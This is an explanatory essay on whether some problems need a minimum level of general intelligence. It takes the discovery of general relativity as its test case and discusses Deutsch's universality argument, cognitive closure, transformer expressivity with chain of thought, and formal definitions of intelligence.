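# Levels of general intelligence and whether some problems need a minimum level

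## What it means for a problem to need a minimum level of intelligence

People, animals and machines differ in how well they solve problems. Computer scientists, psychologists and philosophers disagree about how much those differences matter given enough time. Some think intelligence comes in degrees and harder problems need more of it, so a mind or machine below a certain level of general capability will never solve some problems, however long it works. General capability here means how well a system solves many unrelated kinds of problems, including kinds new to it. Others think a system either is a general reasoner or is not, and that stronger general reasoners are only faster than weaker ones. On this view, any general reasoner can solve every solvable problem if it has enough time, memory and help.

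A useful test case is whether a person of ordinary ability could have found general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein began working on in 1907 and completed in November 1915. The hypothetical person has a thousand years, paper and a library of what physicists and mathematicians had published by 1907, and stays healthy and willing throughout.

Einstein's own search took eight years. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, stresses that the observations of the time gave little reason to seek a new theory. Experiments agreed with Newton's account of gravity to great accuracy, and astronomers blamed the one known discrepancy, a slight drift in Mercury's orbit, on an undiscovered planet. Einstein started instead from the thought that acceleration mimics gravity. In 1912 he saw that he needed the mathematics of curvature and turned to a friend, the mathematician Marcel Grossmann.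 Grossmann picked out the right mathematical object and came close to the right equations, but he and Einstein dropped them because they wrongly believed the equations could not reproduce Newton's law where gravity is weak. In 1913 they published a different theory. According to Sauer (2013), in *Marcel Grossmann and his contribution to the general theory of relativity*, it had every ingredient of the final theory except the correct field equations, which relate the curvature of space and time to matter and energy. Einstein took two more years to return to the approach they had dropped.

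So the person in the question would rely heavily on the library. *Albert Einstein's Methodology* (2012) quotes Einstein as saying that Grossmann helped only as a guide to the mathematical literature and "contributed nothing of substance to the results". If that is fair, a patient reader might manage without a collaborator. Zahavy's account gives Grossmann more credit, which suggests that the person may need a collaborator as well as books.

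The closest thing to an experiment on this question uses language models in place of people. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model on nothing later than 1911 to see whether it arrives at general relativity. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report, describes a similar attempt by an independent researcher, who used a model trained only on text from before 1900. He gave it puzzling observations from the period and Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an elevator. It once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it mostly failed. The failures are hard to interpret because the model may have lacked capability, time, or enough text to learn from. Successes are also hard to interpret because later material can leak into the training text. Such a leak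 allowed another team's model, supposedly limited to 1930, to sometimes answer questions about the 1950s correctly.

### Three meanings of "threshold"

Somebody who says that general relativity lies above a threshold may mean that finding it takes a *minimum level* of capability, below which nobody succeeds. "Threshold" can also mean a *plateau*, a level above which more capability makes no further difference to success. If general relativity has a plateau and Einstein was on it, a far greater mind would have found the theory sooner but would have been no more likely to find it. Some people instead mean a *jump*, a point where a small rise in capability lets a solver solve many more problems. Unlike a minimum level, which a single problem can have, a jump applies to a whole set of problems.

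Problems can have minimum levels without there being a sudden jump in how many a solver can handle. If a thousand problems have minimum levels spread evenly along a capability scale from 0 to 100, each extra point makes ten more problems solvable, and there is no jump. If all thousand have a minimum level of 40, a solver that goes from 39 to 40 gains all of them at once and nothing afterwards. The view that any general reasoner can solve any solvable problem resembles this second case. Its supporters accept that minimum levels exist, since a thermostat cannot discover general relativity, but they deny that there are any more above the point where general reasoning begins.

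### Absolute and practical limits

A failure is an absolute limit if no amount of time, memory or retrying would remove it, and a practical limit if more of these would remove it but nobody could supply enough.

The best-known absolute limit is the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. But this limit applies to strong and weak machines alike, so it sets no minimum level. For a problem to need a minimum level of intelligence even with unlimited time, some absolute limit must apply to weaker minds but not to stronger ones. The mistake of 1913 suggests what such a limit might look like. Suppose that our reader in the library makes the same mistake and cannot doubt it. Every new attempt ends where the last one did, and a thousand years make no difference. If the reader instead has a one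 in a hundred chance of doubting it each year, success within a thousand years is nearly certain. If the yearly chance is one in ten million, the chance over a thousand years is about one in ten thousand. The reader will then almost surely die without the theory, but because of a practical limit, not an absolute one. An observer who saw only the failure could not tell which kind of limit had caused it.

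Many practical limits come from combinatorial growth, the rapid rise in the number of possible arrangements, or of steps needed, as a problem gets larger. Take a traveller who wants the shortest route through a set of cities and compares every order of visiting them:

| Cities | Possible orderings | Time at one ordering a second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | 2 minutes |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 6 weeks |
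| 20 | about 2.4 × 10^18 | 77 billion years |

A person working this way without sleep could finish 13 cities in a thousand years, but not 14. A better method, from 1962, stores the best route through each subset of the cities so that it doesn't have to be worked out again. It needs roughly 400 million steps for 20 cities, which would take about 13 years at one step a second.

In principle, blind search can also reach a scientific theory. Yampolskiy (2011) observes in *Efficiency Theory* that a list of all possible strings of symbols would contain all the knowledge anyone will ever have. The field equations of general relativity fit on one line. If that line has 20 symbols from an alphabet of 50, there are about 10^34 candidates, and a thousand years has only about 3 × 10^10 seconds. No absolute limit stops an ordinary person from writing the equations down, but the person would also have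 to recognise them.

### What counts as solving a problem

Finding a solution can take far more computation than checking one. Yampolskiy gives the example of two 87-digit prime numbers and their product. Anyone who knows long multiplication can confirm the product in a day, but finding the two primes from the product takes a great deal of computation. The P versus NP question, which remains open, is whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Yampolskiy suggests that if the answer is no, intelligence has an upper limit, because some problems would have no fast method for any mind to find.

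General relativity can be divided up in the same way. Einstein took from 1907 to 1915 to find it. Part of the checking was far quicker. On 18 November 1915, a week before he had the final equations, he announced that his current version gave the right orbit for Mercury. Zahavy distinguishes the leap to a theory's premises from the work of deriving their consequences, and counts the Mercury calculation as the latter. Many physics students manage to understand the theory with a textbook. Applying it may require even less intelligence, since an engineer can use a formula to make the theory's corrections to the clocks of navigation satellites. Even if finding general relativity requires a minimum level of intelligence, understanding it may not require the same minimum, or any minimum at all.

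Solving one problem is also different from solving every member of a problem class, which is a family of problems of one kind, usually with no limit on how large its members can be. A solver who is lucky or has had a hint needs very little ability to solve a single problem with a fixed answer, since the answer could be printed on a card. But a solver who gets every member of an unlimited class right must have some method, because no card could hold all the answers.

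The Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that researchers often use to test planning, is a class of this kind. It has three pegs and *n* disks of different sizes, stacked on one peg in order of size with the largest at the bottom. The player must rebuild the stack on another peg, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A child can memorise the seven moves for three disks. The general method is to move the top *n* − 1 disks to the spare peg, move the largest disk, and then move the *n* − 1 disks back on top of it. Each added disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* disks take 2^*n* − 1 moves, or 1,023 for 10 disks and 1,048,575 for 20. There is no shorter solution, because the largest disk cannot move until all the others are on the spare peg.

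At one move a second, a thousand years is long enough to solve the tower puzzle with 34 disks but not with 35. A clever idea cut the search in the traveller's problem from billions of years to 13 years, but no idea can reduce the number of moves the tower needs, because the moves themselves are the answer. Giving up on 35 disks therefore doesn't show that a player who knows the method lacks intelligence.

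### Universality and the length of programs

The view that general reasoners differ only in speed and memory draws on a theorem about computers. A Turing machine, which Turing described in 1936, has a tape of unlimited length and a finite table of rules. At each step it reads one square of the tape, looks up the rule for that symbol and its current state, writes a symbol, moves one square and possibly changes state. Turing showed that one such machine can read a description of any other from its tape and do exactly what that machine would do. This is called computational universality, the ability to carry out any computation given the right program and enough time and memory. An ordinary laptop is universal except that its memory is finite. A person with a pencil and endless paper is also universal, because they can look up the rules and write the symbols by hand.

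The person in the library could therefore carry out by hand any program that leads to general relativity, but the theorem does not supply the program. The physicist David Deutsch holds that people can explain anything that can be explained, which is a much stronger claim than that they can follow any set of rules. In *Self-Improving AI* (2007), J. S. Hall asks whether learning machines have some level of capability, analogous to universality, at which a program can improve itself without limit. Hall treats this as a hypothesis separate from the formal result. A commenter on the forum post *Per reductionism, nothing should be fundamentally incomprehensible or fundamentally beyond reckoning* thinks that a general architecture needs only memory combined with a simple control mechanism, and that many animals already have one. After that, the commenter says, most improvement comes from more memory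 and better algorithms. If the commenter is right, universality alone cannot explain why people do physics and other animals do not.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) describes Kolmogorov complexity as a map from an output to the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A very short program can print a million zeros, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly needs a program about as long as the record itself. The measure ignores running time, so the million or so moves that solve a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi count as simple, because a few lines of code can print them all. It is also a poor guide to how hard an object is to find. General relativity looks compact now, but Zahavy notes that such simplicity is often visible only afterwards, and Einstein went through abandoned tensors and wrong equations before he reached the theory.

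### General capability and *g*

Psychologists often use "general intelligence" for *g*, the statistical factor behind the finding that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. *g* differs from general capability because it describes differences within a population. If everybody were equally able, there would be no differences to correlate and no *g*, however capable everybody was. A person's score on *g* shows where they stand relative to other people, not how far people are from chimpanzees or machines. Tests of *g* can still be relevant to the narrower question of whether differences among people are ever large enough that some people could never solve a problem that others can.

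Exams also don't rank people very reliably by what they will go on to discover. According to Sauer, Einstein averaged 4.91 out of 6 in the 1900 final examinations at the Swiss polytechnic in Zurich, while Grossmann averaged 5.23. Einstein came fourth of five in his group, but the group was highly selected, and even its fourth-placed student was far above ordinary ability.

### Rating problems by the least intelligence they need

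Yampolskiy gives an explicit version of the idea that problems have minimum levels. He defines intelligence as the ability to design algorithms that are more efficient than brute force, which tries every possible answer. He then proposes rating an algorithm by "the minimum intelligence level required to design an algorithm or to understand it". Brute force rates near the bottom, because almost anyone can think of it and see why it works. He places the AKS primality test much higher. This test decides whether a number is prime, and its running time grows only as a fixed power of the number of digits. He extends the rating from algorithms to problems, and speculates that it could be shown that settling P versus NP requires an IQ of at least some value X.

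This defines a minimum without showing that one exists. Yampolskiy offers no proof for any particular problem, and says that the measure can't be computed given present understanding of intelligence. He suggests estimating it roughly by counting the scientific papers on a problem, since a solver would have to master them all. But that measures how much there is to learn, and a reader with enough time and a library could learn it. The same objection applies to the AKS example, which he calls hard partly because it relies on a lot of background knowledge. His more testable suggestion is that ranking algorithms by the intelligence they need would predict the order of their discovery, and that scientific cultures working independently would discover them in much the same order. Even a good match wouldn't show whether the later algorithms needed greater intelligence or just more accumulated work.

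The rating also assumes that all solvers can be ranked on one scale. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) objects that a task's complexity varies from person to person and that no single definition can quantify it precisely. If so, a problem might have different minimum levels for solvers with different strengths.

A bigger gap is that the definition has no time limit. Designing an algorithm in an afternoon may take far more intelligence than designing it in a thousand years. Yampolskiy himself notes that brute force can produce efficient algorithms, by trying all possible algorithms up to a certain length until a better one turns up. With unlimited time and a way to recognise the better algorithm, a solver would need only enough intelligence to run that search. An argument for a higher minimum must either specify how much time the solver has or show that the search would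 fail for some reason other than taking too long.

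## The argument that any general reasoner can solve any solvable problem

The best-known defender of the view that general reasoners differ only in speed and memory is David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he replies to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who points out that a chimpanzee can't understand quantum theory and suggests that parts of reality may be beyond human brains in the same way. Deutsch thinks this is impossible, for these reasons:

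1. Human brains are computationally universal, apart from limits of speed and memory.
2. Tools can make up for those limits. People have long extended their memory with pencil and paper, and they now extend their speed with computers.
3. If there were a limit that no tool could remove, part of the world would have no explanation. Deutsch regards that idea as "an appeal to the supernatural".
4. So people can, in principle, understand anything that any other mind can understand.

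Deutsch accepts that people can't solve everything in practice. In *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview by Dwarkesh Patel, he says that some travelling salesman problems are too large for anyone to solve within the age of the universe. He treats this as a matter of speed, which people could increase by using the same computers as a faster mind.

Another mind might also have special hardware for certain ideas. Deutsch answers this in the interview by imagining someone born without the part of the brain that produces mathematical insight. That part exchanges signals with the rest of the brain, so an artificial device that computed the same responses could replace it. If brain parts only compute, this seems right, but it changes the question, because the person in the library had paper and a thousand years but no implant. If finding general relativity took a device that somebody else had to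 design first, the unaided reader would be below the minimum level, even though the device could raise the reader above it.

Deutsch also thinks that the ability to explain arrived all at once, in what he calls a jump to universality. One of his examples is written numbers. A system with a separate sign for each power of ten eventually needs new signs for larger numbers. A small change, letting a digit's position determine its value, removes this limit, and ten signs are then enough for every whole number. Deutsch expects artificial intelligence to arrive through a similar jump, and he guesses that every true AI would be a person, meaning a general-purpose explainer. His view therefore has a single jump, where general reasoning begins, and no higher levels above it.

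He only tentatively believes that there is a single jump. He accepts that there could be several levels of universality, but says he knows of no plausible argument for them. His own example suggests such an argument, though. A notation that can write every whole number can't write one half until somebody adds fractions, and fractions can't express the square root of 2. Each notation is universal for a particular kind of number. Similarly, a mind might be able to produce every explanation of one kind and none of another.

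### Differences between people

If every person is a universal explainer, something other than a lack of basic ability must explain why some people never learn quantum physics. Patel doubts this. He cites a survey that put 21 to 24 percent of American adults at the lowest level of literacy, where people cannot find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip, and asks whether they could have created the theory of quantum computing.

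Deutsch accepts that brain damage can stop a person from learning such things. But he thinks a problem affecting nearly a quarter of the population must lie in those people's software, meaning the ideas, habits and interests they have acquired or were born with. He compares them to an English speaker who would like to know Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work. When his own relatives had to emigrate, they soon spoke languages they had never expected to learn. He thinks people who cannot read a licence live, in effect, in a different culture, and would have to learn much of ours before they could understand quantum computers.

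Patel objects that the IQ scores of identical twins raised apart have a correlation of about 0.8, roughly the same as when people take the test twice on different days. Deutsch replies that researchers can't control for everything. He suggests that IQ might depend on how adults treat a child around the age of four, and that twins who look alike might be treated similarly. Patel points out that adoptive parents in different families would then have to respond in the same way to a trait that no researcher has identified. Deutsch's explanation is possible, but he gives no evidence for it.

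The twins don't refute him either, because he accepts that software can be genetic and denies only that this makes it unchangeable. The problem is that although universal hardware would run better software if it had any, a person's present software may never find the better version, or accept it when somebody offers it. For example, a reader who cannot doubt the mistake of 1913 never reaches the right equations, even with a universal brain.

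Deutsch even guesses that an ape's brain could hold a human mind, given intricate changes to its neurons. If so, apes and people have nearly the same hardware and differ almost entirely in software.

### General intelligence as present or absent

Thane Ruthenis (2023), in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, defends the similar position that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. He compares general intelligence to Turing-completeness (computational universality). A system that falls just short of Turing-completeness cannot model everything that a Turing-complete system can, and there is no intermediate level between the two. He also compares general intelligence to probability theory, in which a few reasonable requirements on beliefs allow only one set of rules for handling uncertainty, so anything that reasons correctly about uncertain matters will follow those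 rules.

These comparisons show that an ability can be all-or-nothing and can have only one correct form. Ruthenis argues that general intelligence is like this because people can model any mathematical object and can also treat many objects as one. A chess player thinks of a series of moves as a strategy, and an economist thinks of a mass of traders as a market. This reduces the load on working memory, the small amount of information that a person can keep in mind at once. The new object may follow different rules from its parts, as a ball does from subatomic particles, but people can learn both sets of rules. Ruthenis concludes that if mathematics can describe everything in nature, people can understand everything in nature, using pen and paper when a system is too large to keep in mind.

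He also thinks any capable mind would need this ability. A mind is smaller than the world, so it has to work with summaries, and it can't know beforehand what kind the next subject will require. Knowing a great deal about biology, for example, helps little with quantum mechanics.

Ruthenis accepts that some general minds perform better than others. They differ in how much computation they have available, and he mentions differences in *g* and in working memory among people. They also differ in how often they use their general intelligence, how easily instinct overrides it, and how skilfully they direct it. People with brains of modern size spent thousands of years hunting and gathering before they built cities. Allowing for these differences makes his view compatible with large differences in achievement, but also hard to test, because a mind that fails at a problem may lack general intelligence,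 or may have it but have too little working memory.

Ruthenis's evidence that people can model anything is a list of things they have modelled. Such a list would leave out anything beyond human thought, whether or not such things exist. In the comments, he replies that if people weren't fully general, they would keep meeting processes that seemed fundamentally beyond understanding, and they don't. A commenter answers that much of the universe did at first seem that way, to people as well as to other animals. The commenter thinks language then let people pool what they had worked out over many generations, and that no sudden change in the mind was needed.

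### How much computational universality explains

No brain or computer is strictly universal, because Turing's machine has an unlimited tape and they have finite memory. A machine with *n* bits of memory has at most 2^*n* states. If it runs for more than 2^*n* steps without outside help, it must return to an earlier state, and it then repeats itself forever. Deutsch's supporters answer that people can make more memory whenever they need it, which is a good answer because a Turing machine also uses only a finite part of its tape at any moment. The remaining limits on storage are practical, such as the supply of paper. But a person can consult notes only a piece at a time, and Turing's theorem doesn't settle the psychological question of whether some insights require holding many ideas in mind at once.

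Allowing people to add memory as they go creates a larger difficulty, because a great many things are universal by that standard. The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that are either live or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell becomes live if it has exactly three. On an unlimited grid, these rules can carry out any computation. The *'computability' directory* on the writer Gwern Branwen's website lists a 2022 paper by Roth showing that even Python's type hints, which are programmers' notes on what kind of data a piece of code expects, are Turing-complete.

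Universality doesn't explain why some systems solve hard problems and others solve none. The Game of Life is universal, so it could run a program that finds a theory of gravity, but only if somebody had already found the program and arranged the cells to match it. From a random start, the grid mostly settles into still shapes and small repeating patterns.

Becoming universal also needn't bring a sudden rise in ability. A system can slowly acquire more memory and better concepts, become universal along the way, and solve hardly any more problems right after that point than right before it.

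### A universality threshold in language models

Language models provide a real example of a universality threshold, which mathematicians can locate fairly precisely. Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks that read text as a series of tokens (words or parts of words). A transformer has a fixed number of layers, each of which processes all the tokens in parallel and passes its results to the next. A model that answers immediately therefore performs only a fixed number of operations one after another, however long the question is.

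Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey what such networks can compute. They describe the limit in terms of circuits. A circuit takes in bits and passes them through gates, each of which performs a simple operation such as AND, OR or NOT. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. The class TC0 contains the yes-or-no problems that circuits can solve under these conditions:

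- The depth stays the same however long the input is.
- The number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.
- A gate can take any number of inputs.
- Besides AND, OR and NOT, the circuit may use majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1.

TC0 circuits are good at tasks that can be split into parts and done at the same time, such as counting, but they seem to be bad at tasks in which each step depends on the one before. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, use the example of combining permutations, which is like following a shell game. Given five cups in a row and a long list of shuffles, the problem is to say where the cups end up.

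This is easy with a pencil. The solver writes down the order of the cups after the first shuffle, uses that line and the second shuffle to write the next line, and continues to the end of the list. Without notes, a solver could work in parallel, combining neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until one result remains. About a thousand shuffles take 10 rounds, and about a million take 20. The number of rounds grows slowly, but for a long enough list it exceeds what a fixed number of layers can do. Researchers widely believe that no TC0 circuit can avoid this limit, though nobody has proved it.

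A language model can use the pencil method if it writes out intermediate steps before it answers, a practice that researchers call chain of thought. Each token it writes becomes part of the text that it reads when producing the next one. The network still has the same number of layers, but now it runs through them again for every token. How much it can compute depends on how many tokens it may write. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, the main results for an input of *n* tokens are these:

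| Written steps allowed | What the model can solve | Type of attention assumed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 | Softmax or averaging |
| In proportion to log *n* | Only problems in TC0 | Softmax |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that a Turing machine solves in polynomial time | Averaging |
| No limit | Anything a Turing machine can compute | Softmax |

Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Attention is the part of a transformer that sets how much each token draws on the others. Real models use softmax attention, which gives every token some weight. Averaging attention is an idealisation that averages the highest-scoring tokens and ignores the rest. In every row, the number of layers is fixed and the number of bits in each stored number grows in proportion to log *n*. The models in the theory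 can also read inputs of any length, whereas real ones have a fixed maximum.

To imitate a Turing machine, the transformer writes down what the machine does at each step and uses this record in place of a tape. To work out which symbol the machine is reading, the transformer adds up the machine's movements to find its current position, looks for the last time the machine was there, and reads off the symbol the machine wrote then.

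The table's gain from polynomially many written steps is unproven, because nobody has shown that polynomial time contains any problem outside TC0. If the two classes are the same, those steps add nothing. The gain from unlimited steps is proven, because some computable problems take more than polynomial time. However, for transformers that store each number in a fixed number of bits, the gain from polynomially many steps is proven too. Such a transformer cannot decide whether most of its input bits are 1 if it answers immediately, but it can with written steps.

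Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on four tasks, using large amounts of artificial data. One task, adding numbers and keeping only the remainder, is in TC0. The others were combining permutations, repeated squaring, and working out the output of a circuit, which researchers believe are serial. When the networks had to answer at once, they needed very many layers to solve the serial tasks or failed altogether. When they could write out steps first, they solved these tasks as long as they had more than a small minimum number of layers.

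This supports Deutsch's claim that a pencil can remove a limit. An architecture that is not universal becomes universal when it can write notes, without any additional layers. But the theorems only show what the architecture could do with suitable weights (the numbers that training adjusts), not that training will find them. In Deutsch's terms, the architecture is hardware and the weights are software. An untrained network has random weights and outputs nonsense, even though it has the same architecture as a trained network that solves hard problems, so universality does not explain the difference between them.

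### From following steps to finding explanations

Ruthenis accepts that general intelligence takes more than Turing-completeness. In the discussion below his post, he says that a general mind also needs a planning method that can use any new model of the world as soon as the mind has built it. Someone who forgot everything about tic-tac-toe, heard the rules again, and had an hour to think would win most games against a machine that moves at random. Ruthenis thinks that this person would work out from the rules alone that the centre square is valuable, before playing even an imaginary game. He thinks that other animals learn what a thing is and what to do about it at the same time, by experience, as when they taste a new fruit.

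The commenter replies that researchers have already combined universal computation with general planning. AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent, plans using every computable model of its surroundings. Computable approximations to it have brought far smaller improvements than better specific methods and accumulated knowledge have. The commenter argues that people surpassed other animals because language let them accumulate more knowledge, and that language also lets someone explain the rules of tic-tac-toe. Ruthenis answers that language requires the all-or-nothing ability. The tic-tac-toe test can't settle this disagreement, because nobody can explain the rules to an animal that lacks language.

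Deutsch's argument has a related gap between carrying out a computation and understanding it. He quotes Einstein as saying "My pencil and I are more clever than I." Suppose the reader in the library receives a complete description of Einstein's brain in 1907 and of everything that would reach his senses, along with rules for calculating what the brain does next. A common rough estimate is that a brain performs 10^15 operations a second. At one operation a second, the reader would need about 32 million years to work out one second of Einstein's thought. With enough time, the reader's calculations would produce the field equations, but the reader might not understand them.

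The philosopher John Searle raised this problem in 1980 with his Chinese room thought experiment. A person in a closed room receives questions in Chinese and follows a rulebook to produce good answers, without knowing any Chinese. Searle concluded that following a program isn't enough for understanding. The usual reply is that the person is only one part of a system, which also includes the rulebook and notes, and that the whole system understands Chinese.

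That reply doesn't help Deutsch much. The problem would get solved, but the reader in the library would contribute only labour. A patient child who had learned a few simple operations on 0s and 1s could do the same work. If this counted as understanding, every such child could already understand all of physics, and we could no longer learn anything interesting about intelligence from the claim.

Deutsch avoids this mistake by distinguishing a universal computer, which can run any program it is given, from a universal explainer, which can create new explanations. He claims that people are both. Turing's theorem supports only the claim about computers, so the claim about explainers needs separate support.

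Deutsch's main support for this claim is the third step of his argument, that a permanent limit on human understanding would make part of the world inexplicable. But "inexplicable" can mean that something has no explanation, or only that people can't find or grasp its explanation. Rees suggested the second, which involves nothing supernatural. Quantum phenomena weren't supernatural before people existed, although no animal on Earth could explain them. To conclude that a limit on human understanding would leave part of the world without an explanation, Deutsch has to assume that people can grasp every explanation, which is what he set out to prove.

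He could fall back on his point about hardware, since any explanation an alien mind had would exist as a pattern of information, and surgeons with good enough tools could give a human brain the same pattern. This would show that every explanation is available to some possible successor of a human being, but not that people as they are can find every explanation, or that an ordinary person could find every one that Einstein could.

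### Truths closed to human minds

Some philosophers hold that parts of the natural world have explanations that human beings will never be able to understand. Colin McGinn (1989), in *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?*, calls this cognitive closure. A kind of mind is closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that theory. A monkey may grasp things that a rat can't, and people grasp things, such as electrons, that a monkey can't. McGinn sees no reason why the series should end with people. The linguist Noam Chomsky separates problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which are beyond them. He considers it a "truism" of biology that human understanding has limits.

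McGinn imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it perceives. It could never form the idea of an atom, but it might still notice the things that atoms explain and remain puzzled by them forever. He thinks people are in this position with consciousness. Some property of the brain must explain it, but looking inward shows people their experiences without showing how these depend on the brain. A complete theory would also have to explain what a bat experiences when it navigates by echoes. McGinn argues that anyone who understood the theory would have to grasp those experiences, and he thinks no human can.

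This would be an absolute limit, but it is not clearly a minimum level of intelligence. McGinn says that minds, like bodies, differ in shape as well as size, and that each suits some tasks more than others. A mind could be unable to grasp a fairly simple theory but able to grasp much harder ones. Solving the problem would then take a different kind of mind, which might be no better than ours at most other things.

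The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991), in *The Brain and its Boundaries*, replies that the monkey is a poor comparison. It isn't baffled by questions about electrons, because it can't understand them, whereas people do understand questions about consciousness. He asks for an example of a creature that definitely understands a question but could never understand the answer. Fermat's Last Theorem isn't a clear example. Many people understand what it states and few can follow the proof, but it is hard to say whether the others could never follow it or just haven't spent the necessary years on it.

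Dennett also points out that Chomsky and the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who both believe in such limits, think people can understand an unlimited number of sentences. Some of those sentences presumably state the answers to the supposed mysteries. This objection is weaker than it looks, because a person can recognise a sentence's grammar without having the concepts its words express.

Vlerick and Boudry (2017) give a more careful answer in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*. They distinguish two meanings of "understanding" something, which are having a true theory of it and grasping that theory intuitively. Physicists can use the equations of quantum mechanics to predict how particles behave, even if nobody can picture a particle being in two places at once. In *The end of science?*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) give the example of the tesseract, the four-dimensional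 counterpart of a cube. Nobody can picture one the way people picture a cube, but anyone can count its edges. Moving a cube in a fourth direction gives 12 edges at its starting position, 12 at its final position, and one traced out by each of its 8 corners, making 32.

Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn's evidence concerns only intuitive grasp. McGinn describes how the head spins when people think about consciousness and the brain, but physicists have found true theories that made their heads spin just as much. This objection is convincing, but it doesn't prove his conclusion false. Vlerick and Boudry acknowledge that they have not shown the human mind to be open to everything.

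Boudry and colleagues also suggest that human thought may be like a universal computer, while the thought of other animals is like an adding machine, which can never do more than its design allows. To show how easily people can underestimate a mind, they imagine alien scientists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago. The visitors might have concluded that human brains, having evolved among medium-sized objects at low speeds, would never understand curved space-time. Human biology has changed little since, yet people now understand it thanks to mathematics, instruments and cooperation. If science does have limits, Boudry and colleagues expect them to be practical, with progress slowing gradually as each advance requires more resources but never reaching a point where it must stop.

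Boudry and colleagues challenge anyone who believes in a permanent mystery to show that no possible combination of tools could ever solve it. Nobody could show this, because nobody can list the tools of the future. But Deutsch would find it equally hard to show that some combination will always succeed. When the science writer John Horgan asked him about consciousness, he answered that "nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery" (*Is science infinite?*, Scientific American). Past successes make that hope reasonable, but they came from many people building on one another's work for thousands of years. Boudry and colleagues say that the limits of a single isolated brain are often trivial or uninteresting, but those limits could decide whether one person alone in a library succeeds in the search for general relativity.

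## Models in which intelligence comes in degrees

Deutsch and Ruthenis think a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. Researchers who try to measure intelligence usually treat it as a quantity, so one mind or machine can have slightly more of it than another. This doesn't imply that any problem requires a minimum level of intelligence, because a weaker solver may just have a smaller chance of success.

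### Performance across all environments

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many kinds of environment. They picture an agent that repeatedly takes an action and then receives an observation and a reward. In one example, somebody tosses two coins, and the agent wins a dollar if it guesses the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time. A smarter agent keeps count of the results and changes its guess if the coins turn out to be biased.

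An agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

where the symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, a rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, and the sum Σ runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
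- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of its shortest description as a program.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.

The score is therefore a weighted sum of the agent's performance in all environments, with simpler environments counting more. Legg and Hutter choose these weights because intelligent agents prefer simple explanations. For example, after the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

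An agent that acts at random scores very low. An agent that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards after which observations scores higher, but it can't learn to alternate between two actions, because the table doesn't include its last action. An agent that keeps a longer record can learn this. One that also looks two steps ahead can give up a small reward now for a larger one later. AIXI, the ideal agent, has the highest possible score. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, ranks below the agent with the simple table because it can only play chess.

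This ranking sets no useful minimum for any particular problem. Suppose that there are only three environments, with descriptions of 2, 3 and 10 bits, so that their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/1,024. An agent that is perfect in the simplest environment and gets nothing elsewhere scores 0.25. An agent that gets nothing in the simplest environment and is perfect in the other two scores about 0.126, yet it masters the most complex environment while the higher-scoring agent fails there. The formula guarantees only that an agent with full reward in some environment scores at least that environment's weight, and the weight shrinks as the environment becomes more complex. (Legg also proved a theorem that does set a minimum, on how complex a predictor must be to learn certain sequences.)

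A very complex environment can still be easy. Legg and Hutter describe one that gives the agent full reward whatever it does. They suggest that a problem is hard if even its simplest good solution is complex, but their formula doesn't use this definition of difficulty. Since no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity, nobody can calculate an agent's exact score.

The formula doesn't account for how long an agent thinks between actions, so differences in score are not just differences in speed. The table-keeper would not learn to alternate even if it had a thousand years for every move. This weak agent has an absolute limit that a slightly stronger agent doesn't have. Deutsch could reply that the table-keeper isn't a general reasoner. Legg and Hutter's simple examples don't settle whether general reasoners also differ in this way.

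### Learning efficiency and limited resources

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill at a task is a poor sign of intelligence, because developers can produce as much skill as they like by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. A person who plays chess well must have learned it and can usually learn many other things, whereas a chess program's skill may have come entirely from its programmers. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differ from that experience. If two players start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard, one after ten games and the other after ten thousand, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

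A slow learner can catch up by practising for longer only if the practice brings new experience, so Chollet's measure fits the view that general reasoners differ only in speed less well than it first appears. The person looking for general relativity has a fixed library, and rereading it for a thousand years adds no new measurements. If that person needs more examples than the physics of 1907 contained, extra time alone won't help, whereas a more efficient learner might manage with what was there.

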